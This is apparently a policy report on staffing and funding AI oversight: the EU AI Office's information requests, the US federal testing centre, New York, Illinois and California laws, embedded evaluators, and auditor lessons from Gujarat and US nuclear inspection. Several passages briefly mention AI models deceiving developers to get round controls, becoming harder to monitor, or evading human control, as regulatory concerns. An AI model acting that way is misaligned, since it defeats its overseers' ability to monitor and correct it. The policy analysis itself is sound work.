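The Office began using Article 91 within its first month. Mondaq dates the first requests to 29 August, while Mätzler, who represents model providers, gives 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The earlier date is almost certainly right, because Borak's *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (2026) reported on 26 August that the companies had already been sent the requests. The later date probably comes from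 Virkkunen's LinkedIn announcement, which she posted during the weekend of 29 and 30 August, according to Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026).

In October Virkkunen said that questions about safety had gone to about ten companies with the most advanced models, and questions about copyright and training data to about 20 (TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*). The sum roughly matches the Commission's announced total of "more than 30" companies. Mondaq gives more than 30 for the copyright requests alone, but that figure is probably the total for both groups. She confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients, but the Commission hasn't published a full list.

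The Office chose companies for the safety group based on the capability of their models. According to Mondaq, the copyright group consisted of companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor taken part in informal talks with the Office. This looks like a sensible use of a small team. A missing summary is easy to spot, and much the same letter can go to every company that hasn't published one. The safety questions covered security, independent outside evaluation and the monitoring of models after release. Judging the replies takes experts, and the safety unit has fewer than four people for each of those ten companies.

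The Office also sent the companies guidance on how outside evaluations should work. Virkkunen told reporters that models had become so advanced that assessing them was increasingly difficult and took talent, expertise and time. Relying on outside evaluators leaves much of the testing to the developers and the firms they hire. In an open letter in November, Pour Demain and other groups objected that the Act's most demanding duties rest on what companies declare about themselves, and asked the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computing use and evaluation results (Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Their objection seems right to me on staffing grounds as well as in principle, because an office that can't run a test itself will struggle to judge whether a plausible answer is sound.

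Before enforcement began, Christoph suggested asking every company that signed the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, to show how it was keeping its commitments. He thought this would establish a routine baseline and reveal problems early. The August round of questions came close to that for the ten or so most advanced developers, but it won't prevent a coverage gap unless the Office repeats it on a fixed schedule.

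The Commission's guidelines also say that companies that haven't signed the code can expect more requests. Meta hasn't signed, and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. Without a list of the companies that received requests, outsiders can't tell whether either has faced extra scrutiny as a result.

By late November the Office had sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their safety incidents. It asked how many there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. The open letter urged the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, where necessary, fines. The lack of a fine in the first few months is weak evidence that the Office lacks resolve. The Commission opened proceedings against X within months of the Digital Services Act's rules taking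 effect for large platforms, but Christoph notes that none of its early cases produced a fine in the first year.

### Complaints without published deadlines

The Office's three reporting channels, for the public, insiders and companies that build on others' models, could bring in any amount of work. The Commission promises to keep reports confidential. Its announcement gives no deadline for a first reply, no order in which the Office will take cases and no estimate of how many reports the Office expects.

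Complaints from the public may add to the Office's workload. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports that people can use the complaint tool for systems within the Office's remit. National authorities will share enforcement with the Office.

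If the Office received 500 complaints a year and each took one working day, they would occupy two or three people full time. The compliance unit could manage that with little effect on the safety unit's testers. But a single credible message from an insider about a hidden security failure could occupy several of those testers for weeks. The number of complaints is therefore a poor measure of the work they create, and the Office would do better to publish how long serious reports wait for a specialist.

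### Which companies, which risks

Touzet thinks the Office should concentrate its few staff on the small number of companies with the most capable models, and shouldn't wait for a major incident. Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told Dagens PS that the Commission must resist the temptation to spend all its enforcement resources on cybersecurity and loss of control, and shouldn't let headlines determine its supervision priorities. In November the AI Act's Advisory Forum, where companies and civil society advise on the law, elected her one of its two co-chairs.

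Touzet's and Lázaro Cabrera's recommendations are largely compatible. Touzet's are mainly about which companies to examine and Lázaro Cabrera's about which risks, so an office could follow both by examining ten companies for the full range of harms. Touzet also told Soares that the Office shouldn't neglect biological risks and loss of control merely because no visible "warning shot" had occurred, so both object to basing priorities on the latest incident.

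They do conflict over staff time. The Office has 72 people and can't examine every developer in depth, so time spent on whether a mid-sized company's model treats people unfairly leaves less for the leading developers. Touzet has the better argument about where the safety unit should work, since its specialists are scarce and their skills matter most for the most capable models. Lázaro Cabrera's warning applies to what those specialists investigate. The unit is strong in cybersecurity, which makes it easy to keep investigating cyber incidents. Virkkunen says that current risks are mainly in that field, while biological weapons may become a problem later. Because hiring takes months, the Office would need to start recruiting biologists well before such a problem appeared.

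The record so far doesn't settle the dispute. The August requests covered copyright as well as safety, so it is hard to argue that they were a reaction to headlines. The November questions did follow the news, but an incident is also evidence that a company's controls failed, and ignoring it would be a worse mistake for a regulator than reacting to the news.

Touzet's approach also depends on the list of leading companies staying short. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) argues that the list may grow, because many more companies could produce frontier models if progress stops coming mainly from scaling up pretraining, the costly first stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. According to the paper, the Office would then need an explicit rule for deciding whom to examine, rather than a general sense of which models matter.

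## The United States federal testing centre

The American centre, CAISI (renamed CAISSI in autumn 2026), lacks the legal powers of the EU's AI Office and the funding of Britain's institute. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it and shifted its focus towards national security and foreign AI. Its staff have a good reputation. During 2026, however, it lost two directors, stopped publishing its assessments and began to answer informally to the White House.

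### Twenty to thirty people

The centre had 20 to 30 full-time employees in March 2026, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* (Mahmood, 2026), a brief for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports President Trump. Some people have left since, so the number may now be lower. Most of the staff are computer scientists, engineers and machine-learning experts. The head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* describes the team as among the strongest technical talent in Washington.

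Testing is only part of the centre's job. Mahmood lists 15 tasks that the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 gave it, of which four are evaluations. The others include helping to set security standards for data centres and coordinating hackathons. Other agencies, such as the intelligence services, also send it more and more requests.

FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that Congress gave the centre $10 million in each of fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, puts the annual operating budget at $15 million because it includes a $10 million loan, spread over fiscal 2025 and 2026, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances upgrades to government technology. The higher figure fairly measures what the centre could spend in those two years but overstates its lasting income, because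 the loan period ended with fiscal 2026 on 30 September.

The $10 million roughly covers the present team. The Institute for Progress estimates that a technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including $195,200 in salary, so 25 people would cost $8.75 million and leave little for computing. Even with more money, the centre would find it hard to offer higher pay. Mahmood says bonuses can raise ordinary federal pay to $250,600 at most, while the median software engineer at an AI company earns over $500,000. Recruits from industry also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies.

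### What $84 million would buy

The Institute for Progress estimated that the centre's tasks would cost $26 million a year in a limited version and $84 million a year in a fully equipped one. It divided the larger budget by type of work. The staff numbers in the table are a rough conversion at $350,000 per person, and they are too high if some of the money would be spent on anything other than staff.

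| Work in the $84 million version | Annual cost | Approximate staff |
|---|---|---|
| Bringing AI experts into government | $3.5 million | 10 |
| Developing evaluations and standards | $24.6 million | 70 |
| Monitoring AI progress and running evaluations | $13.7 million | 39 |
| Sharing findings, international standards, work with industry | $10.2 million | 29 |

These lines add up to $52 million, or about 150 people. The institute then adds one support post for every six to ten technical staff and 10% for overheads. Contractors and grants add another 10% to that sum, and computing adds 8%. These additions bring the total to between $74 million and $79 million, so the remaining $5 million to $10 million may be for senior people paid above the standard rate.

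Building tests is the biggest item, though the institute expects it to need fewer people later. It argues that a finished set of tests can run for many years before needing major changes, and that the engineers can then move to running them. This looks optimistic, given how often Britain's institute has to replace its tests with harder ones.

The $84 million figure is probably too high for inspection alone, because it includes much work on standards, foreign competition and government adoption of AI. Under the $26 million version, the centre would still test new American and foreign models for the main risks, such as cyber-attacks and chemical and biological weapons, but would have little time for anything else.

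### Twenty million or a hundred

The White House requested $27 million for fiscal 2027, close to the amount for the limited version. The request predates Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whose hacking abilities surprised much of the government.

The main bill in Congress, H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would authorise even less, at $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. An authorisation doesn't supply any money, so Congress would still have to appropriate it each year. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on 18 June 2026. The House Science Committee says it approved the bill a week later by 29 votes to 0.

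Obernolte himself called the $20 million "insufficient". Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that he offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know how much the centre needed. Transformer attributes the $20 million to a House rule that caps what such a bill can add. At a hearing in July, Obernolte said that the centre would really need "closer to $100 million a year". This is a politician's estimate, given without a breakdown, but it is close to the Institute for Progress's $84 million and at the top of the $50 million to $100 million that Mahmood recommends.

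No vote by the full House has been reported since June. According to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026), Obernolte said in late November that Republicans hoped to pass a wider AI bill, dating from the summer, before the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. The bill would give the centre $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. It appears to be the one he drafted with the Democrat Lori Trahan. Transformer wrote in July that the clause overriding state laws in that bill had left it almost no chance of passing. Any bill that hasn't become law by 3 January lapses.

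Democrats will then control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives the margins as at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. This needn't hurt the centre. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the science committee, said she would have supported the $100 million, and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told the July hearing that the centre could "certainly benefit from more resources". However, agreement that the centre needs money has so far brought it very little funding.

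### From April to November 2026

In April the Commerce Department appointed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, as director, but he held the post for only four days. The White House had him removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post account cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. Chris Fall, an Energy Department official in Trump's first term, replaced him. In May the Commerce Department took down a web page about the centre's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI without explanation.

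In June the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments. The Wall Street Journal linked the decision to growing national security concerns, and there is a case for secrecy when a report describes how to get a model to attack a network. Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, nevertheless asked the White House to let the centre publish as much as possible. In his letter, he pointed out that earlier reports on security flaws in DeepSeek's models had helped businesses avoid unsafe products (Office of Senator Budd, 2026).

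The same month, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. The centre seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but Transformer found that the tests had little influence on the decision, which resulted from a struggle among the president's advisers.

Fall resigned in July after three months. A department official said that his appointment had been interim from the start (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, also became acting head of the centre, which still had no permanent leader in early November.

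On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. A White House official said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to White House decision-making on AI. According to CNA, a Commerce official said Lutnick had invited both men six months earlier to co-manage the centre. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that the arrangement was informal (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, 2026).

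The administration's explanation is plausible. The advisers decided what to do about Mythos and Fable without waiting for a report from NIST, and they may listen more to testers who work beside them. Some supporters also think the move could bring more funding. Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the technology industry. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but outsiders cannot check because publication has stopped.

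### What a bigger budget would have prevented

A shortage of money didn't cause any of these events. If the centre had received $100 million a year, Burns would still have been a former Anthropic employee, and the White House could still have stopped publication and changed the reporting line.

More money might have kept some of the staff who left and would have paid for deeper tests. Transformer notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several weaknesses found by the British institute and none found by the American centre. That comparison may be a little unfair, since Anthropic has credited the centre with finding weaknesses in its safeguards before. But the centre's team is a third of the size of the institute's, so it will probably still miss more weaknesses.

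H.R. 9363 would protect the centre less than its supporters suggest. It would give the centre a basis in law, making it harder for a later administration to abolish, but the provision expires after five years. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) lets the Commerce Secretary appoint the director and sets no fixed term or grounds for dismissal, so the centre could again lose a director after four days. The centre could choose whether to publish, but would need a company's consent to publish anything the company had supplied. The bill also gives the centre no power to regulate, and it bars any government from regulating a company using information that the company gave the centre.

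Under one clause that addresses the coordination problem, the director would take part in any White House process on AI policy and could send assessments straight to the National Security Council. The president's advisers would get the centre's findings quickly without moving its leaders out of the Commerce Department.

To prevent the events of 2026, a law would have had to give the director a fixed term with dismissal only for cause, require the centre to publish everything that isn't classified, and name the official to whom it reports. The protection from dismissal might not survive in court, because Americans disagree about how far the Constitution lets Congress limit a president's power to dismiss officials. A duty to publish looks safer, and it would also make political interference easier to spot. These provisions would protect the centre's independence, but they wouldn't have given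 it a say over Mythos and Fable. That would have required legal authority over releases.

### The June order and the intelligence agencies

Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed on 2 June, gives the leading role in pre-release testing to other agencies. Under the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) develop a classified process for measuring how well models can hack. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The Commerce Department, through NIST, is one of several offices the three must consult. Even this role was a late addition, according to BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), which compares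 the order with a draft from May.

Developers may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The draft allowed up to 90 days, and some in industry wanted 14. Thirty days is about 21 working days, just above the 20 in the evaluators' voluntary standard, but a developer may offer less time or refuse. The order rules out any compulsory licence or approval.

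The Treasury also runs a clearinghouse where agencies and companies pool newly found software flaws and coordinate repairs. The order provides no new funding for any of this. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of coverage gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow or if the review is too short. That definition comes from a classified process, so outsiders may not be able to tell which models the government has examined.

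The larger gap is that the order's tests cover only cyber capabilities. A model that hacks poorly would not qualify as a covered model, even if it could help someone make a biological weapon or tended to evade human control. Testing for biological and chemical risks therefore remains with the centre's small team, with whatever help it can get from departments such as Energy. The 30 days also depend on a planned release, so the order doesn't cover models that a company uses only internally, or accidents during the company's own tests, like the one that led to the Hugging Face intrusion.

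A bill from the Democrat Josh Gottheimer and the Republican Mike Lawler, introduced on 10 November, would close some of these gaps. Developers would have to submit covered models to the NSA before release, and the reviews would include chemical, biological and radiological weapons, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The agency would have 30 days, extendable by another 30, and developers would generally have to carry out its recommendations before release. But if the government missed the deadline, for example because the NSA had too few biologists, the developer could release the model without a finished review.

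## State laws and private auditors in the United States

No federal law requires American developers to let anyone examine their models, but New York, Illinois and California have begun to fill this gap. All three states require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. None has set up a large team of inspectors. Illinois will require developers to hire private auditors, and California is building a system to register and supervise such auditors.

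### New York's office

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a safety framework, report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and normally send the state a quarterly summary of any catastrophic risks they have assessed in their internal use of models.

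The Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust office (DIGIT), within the Department of Financial Services, runs the scheme. The act doesn't set the office's size. Governor Hochul announced its first full-time employee, the technology lawyer Marc Gilman, on 21 September 2026 (Spangler, 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Some of the department's existing staff were already working on the law, and WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines* says more full-time staff would join within weeks or months. Finance.ua's *Нью-Йорк усиливает контроль за ИИ* puts the state's budget for the act at $10.4 million. At the $350,000 a year that the Institute for Progress allows for a federal technical employee, that would pay for about 30 people, but the budget also has to cover computer systems, so the office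 will probably be smaller.

The act charges large developers "pro rata shares" of the cost of running the scheme, much as American nuclear plants pay for their own inspection, but it doesn't specify what the shares depend on. If seven companies split $10.4 million equally, each would pay about $1.5 million, or 0.3% of the revenue threshold for the charge. The federal centre charges no supervisory fee, so DIGIT should depend less than the centre does on annual public funding decisions.

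Large developers must also register and renew their registration at least every two years. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has opened a registration portal. The penalty for staying unregistered is $1,000 a day plus the unpaid charges. The daily penalty alone comes to $365,000 a year, about the cost of one technical employee.

DIGIT's scheduled work looks light. Seven developers would send it a total of 28 quarterly summaries a year, plus their registrations. Its incident work may be light too, because the act defines a critical safety incident narrowly. Most of the definition requires death, injury or catastrophic harm (more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt, or over $1 billion in damage). The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get round controls, outside a test designed to elicit such behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic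 risk. The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face caused no reported deaths or injuries, so OpenAI might have had to report it only under the deception clause, if at all.

DIGIT would find it much harder to check whether a developer's summary is true. The act gives the office no power to test a model or visit a company. An earlier version required an annual independent audit, as Mondaq describes, but the final text doesn't. A new research centre at Binghamton University will evaluate AI systems and help DIGIT review the companies' frameworks. According to The Paypers, the centre has $55 million in donations and capital, about five times the budget reported for the act.

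The Attorney General enforces the law and can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Her office set up a unit for this in November and has encouraged AI workers to come forward as whistleblowers (Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026)). A proposed second RAISE Act would bring back independent audits and have the state license the auditors, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026).

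### Illinois makes the audit compulsory

Illinois is the only one of the three states that requires audits. Governor JB Pritzker signed its law, SB 315, in July 2026. Large frontier developers must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after they first qualify as large frontier developers, whichever is later. The auditor checks whether the company complied with the act and assesses its internal controls for compliance. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that auditors must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have demonstrated competence, including technical expertise in frontier AI safety.

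This gives every large developer a baseline inspection once a year, which neither the EU's AI Act nor Britain's voluntary system guarantees. How thorough these inspections will be is less certain. The company picks the auditor, who will mostly check whether it followed the act and its own safety framework, so a company with an undemanding framework could pass.

Incident reports in Illinois go to the Attorney General and the state's emergency management and homeland security agency within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk (Illinois Senate Republicans' *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026)). An emergency agency is used to handling urgent reports, but judging the quality of an audit of OpenAI or Google is a different job, and the state has about a year to find people who can do it.

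### California supervises the auditors

California's main frontier AI law, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement to address opponents' objections, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws that regulate auditors instead.

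AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and transparency. SB 813 sets up a framework for "independent verification organizations", which assess AI systems for safety. According to a California State Assembly analysis written before the bill was signed, a new state commission would write two sets of standards, one for minimum legal compliance and a stricter one for emerging best practice. It would also designate qualified auditors as verification organisations and set procedures for suspending an auditor or removing it from the register.

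Newsom also asked four experts, Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich, what should come next. Their report, published on 18 November 2026, recommends that the state set baseline safety standards and that companies undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment (Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026)). The state would license auditors and could revoke the licences of any that lose their independence or expertise. The state should also consider assigning evaluations to auditors itself, so that companies no longer choose their own auditors (CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*).

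One of the group's tasks was to advise on whether to require evaluators to be embedded in the leading companies. Neither the governor's announcement nor CalMatters' account mentions such a requirement. But independent testing during training would be hard to do from outside, so the main recommendation could still lead to evaluators working inside the companies.

Several of the proposals would need more public staff. The group wants companies to report critical incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and wants the state to be able to order an immediate shutdown of a dangerous model. A state official, not a private auditor, would have to judge within hours whether a shutdown was justified. The report also proposes a surcharge on the fees that companies pay auditors, but the money would go to CalCompute, a public computing cluster, so the state would need other funding for the officials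 who license and check the auditors.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

The companies have meanwhile started their own programmes. Anthropic says Accenture's evaluators will be able to observe training, talk to staff and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys models. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, leads the work. Anthropic and Accenture each plan to put at least $1 billion into AI safety over five years, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

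Anthropic pays Accenture directly. Critics mainly object to the two companies' commercial partnership, announced in December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have significant commercial dealings with the developer it assesses. Anthropic acknowledges that there are no settled standards yet for evaluators' access, reporting and funding. It is discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money, which would address the objection better than any promise from Accenture.

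OpenAI named four organisations as "embedded assessors" in November 2026, including Apollo Research, which studies whether models deceive or scheme. The assessors have access to some internal models and some information about training processes, as well as some contact with employees. They can publish their findings after OpenAI removes confidential information. It is unclear who pays them.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*). If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors have to involve OpenAI before any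 substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had recently fired, called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to withdraw quietly.

OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. The first point is true, and Anthropic concedes it too, but the rule about unapproved employees seems hard to justify on those grounds. The rule is most likely to deter employees who have something to report, and an assessor can't know to ask for someone whose concerns are still unknown.

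Anthropic has promised wider access to a firm with which it has commercial ties, while OpenAI has given narrower access to research organisations. A public inspector with legal powers would not have to accept either commercial ties or narrower access.

The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is broader and vaguer than these programmes. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with President Trump. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. Trump called it "morally binding", NDTV Profit reported, but nobody can enforce it in court. It could still increase demand for auditors well before the Illinois duty begins in 2028, when all the signatories will be looking for much the same few firms.

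### How much public staff an auditor saves

Part of the case for private auditors is that they are not bound by civil service pay scales, while Britain's institute, the AI Office and the federal centre all struggle to match what AI companies offer. Private auditors could also have far more money. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) suggests that each leading company put 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI into a common fund, which it estimates would raise roughly $10 million to $50 million from each company. At $350,000 a person, one company's contribution of $10 million would pay for about 29 people, as many as the federal centre employs, and a contribution of $50 million would pay for more than 140.

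The number of public inspectors that private auditors would replace depends on how closely the state checks their work. Suppose an audit takes ten people eight weeks, or 400 working days, and an inspector has 200 days a year for such work. A state that audited seven developers itself once a year would need 14 inspectors. If private firms did the audits and the state repeated a fifth of the work, the repeats would take 560 days. If the state also spent 70 days reading the reports and 200 vetting ten auditing firms, it would need 830 days in total, or just over four inspectors.

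These durations are illustrative, and the saving of about ten people is probably too high. It would leave four people to cover network security, biology, law and the companies' internal records, with nobody to stand in when one of them was busy. Having two people in each field would take eight staff and reduce the saving to six. These figures exclude complaints, incidents and enforcement, because they take about as much government staff time whoever does the audits.

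States have good reasons to be wary of accepting auditors' reports without checking them, even though this could save more. Rif Saurous of METR, the evaluation nonprofit, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, says evaluators have told her that they have to be careful because they want to be let back in (Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*). Auditors can depend on a company for access even when it doesn't pay them. METR assessed Claude Opus 5.5 without payment, but Anthropic could still review and edit the summary, although METR approved the final text.

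Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology argues that organisations tend to do the minimum when an assessment exists only to satisfy a law. This is a fair warning about Illinois, but a weaker argument for voluntary audits, since a company can also do the minimum, or nothing, when no law applies.

Private auditors also do little to increase the total number of specialists. If an auditing firm hires a virologist from a government institute, the institute has one fewer virologist and more biology reports to check.

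### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on how to keep auditors honest comes from factories in India. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports a two-year experiment run with the environmental regulator in Gujarat. The state already required heavily polluting factories to have a yearly private audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor.

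The experiment covered 473 factories. A random 240 kept the old system, and the other 233 moved to a new one with several changes at once. Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them from a central pool, at a fixed fee high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements. Independent engineers repeated about a fifth of the auditors' readings, chosen at random. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The researchers had independent teams measure emissions in both groups so they could compare the results with the auditors' reports.

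Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. A suspicious number of the reported readings were just under the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading complied. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time also reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement didn't come simply from picking more honest people. The factories responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

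Because the changes were made together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed. A state that copied only the central payment might get a much smaller effect.

Pooled payment is the part that carries over best to AI, because a pool works as well with seven companies as with 473. Several groups have proposed one. Koivula and Tlaie propose that a nonprofit run the fund, choose the assessors and rotate them after a set period. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in and assign the audits. Anthropic has also endorsed pooled payment. Because fees are optional under the federation's plan, a company that expected a bad audit could stay out. New York's compulsory charge on developers would be a better model.

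Random assignment of auditors carries over less well to AI developers. Gujarat's auditors could measure smoke at nearly any factory, whereas a firm that is good at testing for biological risks may know little about network security. If only three firms can do a particular test, a developer will meet the same one every few years, and both sides will expect this. A new auditor also needs time to learn a developer's systems, and the developer will worry about how many outsiders have seen its secrets. Firms with commercial ties to a developer, like Accenture's with Anthropic, would have to drop out of some draws, leaving even fewer to choose from. Random choice among two or three qualified firms would still stop a developer from shopping for a lenient auditor, which is a main purpose of random assignment.

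Checking auditors' work is the hardest part to copy. A second engineer who measures the same chimney's emissions should get roughly the same reading, but a second team that attacks a model's safeguards may succeed where the first failed because it was luckier or had a better method. That wouldn't prove the first team was dishonest or careless. The state would need auditors to keep full records of what they tried and for how long, so that inspectors could repeat the tests. Paying auditors for accuracy would also be risky when nobody knows the right answer.

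Gujarat's regulator could also punish factories severely, which presumably explains why more honest reports led to less pollution. A truthful audit in New York or Illinois will have less effect if the maximum penalty for a developer is a few million dollars.

### The work that stays with government

Even with good private auditors, a public body has to decide who may audit. California's system is the most developed of the three, since SB 813 proposes a commission that could suspend auditors as well as approve them. After approving a firm, the state would need to review its finances and expertise every year or so, because auditors take on new clients and their best staff leave for AI companies.

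Inspectors also have to repeat a sample of the audit work themselves. Repeating a random fifth of the tests in every audit is better than completely redoing one or two of the seven audits each year, which would leave most auditors unchecked for years. If an auditor had misreported five results, inspectors would have a 67% chance of repeating at least one of them, or 89% if the auditor had misreported ten. This assumes that inspectors would recognise a false result, which takes people about as skilled as the auditors. The sample should also cover interviews and records, because inspectors can't learn from repeating tests that the auditor never spoke to the right employee.

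A public body also needs to receive complaints, particularly those about the auditor. An employee who thinks an auditor has missed or buried something can hardly report it to that auditor, which the employer pays. New York's act requires DIGIT to review incident reports from developers but only allows it to review those from the public. This helps a small office control its workload, but the office could lawfully leave a warning from outside the company unread.

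Only government can impose a penalty or order a shutdown. To defend either in court, it needs evidence that its own staff understand and can explain. A developer's lawyers would quickly find out if the state had merely copied an auditor's conclusions. The auditor's files would still save investigators a lot of time, provided the law lets the state see them in full.

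## Resident inspectors at American nuclear plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American nuclear plants, stations resident inspectors permanently at every site and gives every plant a baseline inspection, however good its record. No AI inspection body does either yet. The NRC has done both for decades, and its fleet now numbers about 95 reactors. In 2026 it cut the baseline by about two-fifths, after a long argument about how much inspection a safe industry still needs.

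### Two residents at each site

The American government first tried stationing inspectors at nuclear plants in 1974, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) adopted the idea in 1977 and placed twenty inspectors the next year. The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in March 1979 sped up the programme, and by 1981 every operating site had resident inspectors.

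In 1988, worried about safety performance, the NRC adopted an "N+1" rule that required sites with several reactors to have one more resident inspector than they had reactors, according to an NRC staff paper (1999). In comments released by the NRC (1999), a commissioner concluded that N+1 "has not really served in practice to establish a minimum". The commissioner counted one site with an exemption for good performance, five with vacancies after their exemptions had expired, and seven posts that the agency had left empty while it reconsidered the rule. Residents also went to help at other sites.

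The NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026), a chapter of its inspection manual, now assigns two residents to a site with one or two reactors and three to a site with three. A site with two reactors therefore has one fewer resident than under N+1. A regional office needs written approval from headquarters for any exception. A minimum that the agency can fill is probably better than a higher one that leaves a dozen posts vacant.

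A second resident can also cover when the first is ill or on a course. Under the manual, a site can go no more than three working days in a row without cover, and regional managers must send a substitute for longer absences. Residents keep working when much of the federal government shuts down for lack of a budget.

### Ten years at one plant

Resident inspectors usually live near the plant and see the same managers every day, so the NRC worries that the inspectors will start to think like the managers. It discourages them from social activities that involve plant employees and makes them disclose any earlier relationships with staff or contractors, according to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program* (2022). It also limits how long they can stay at a plant.

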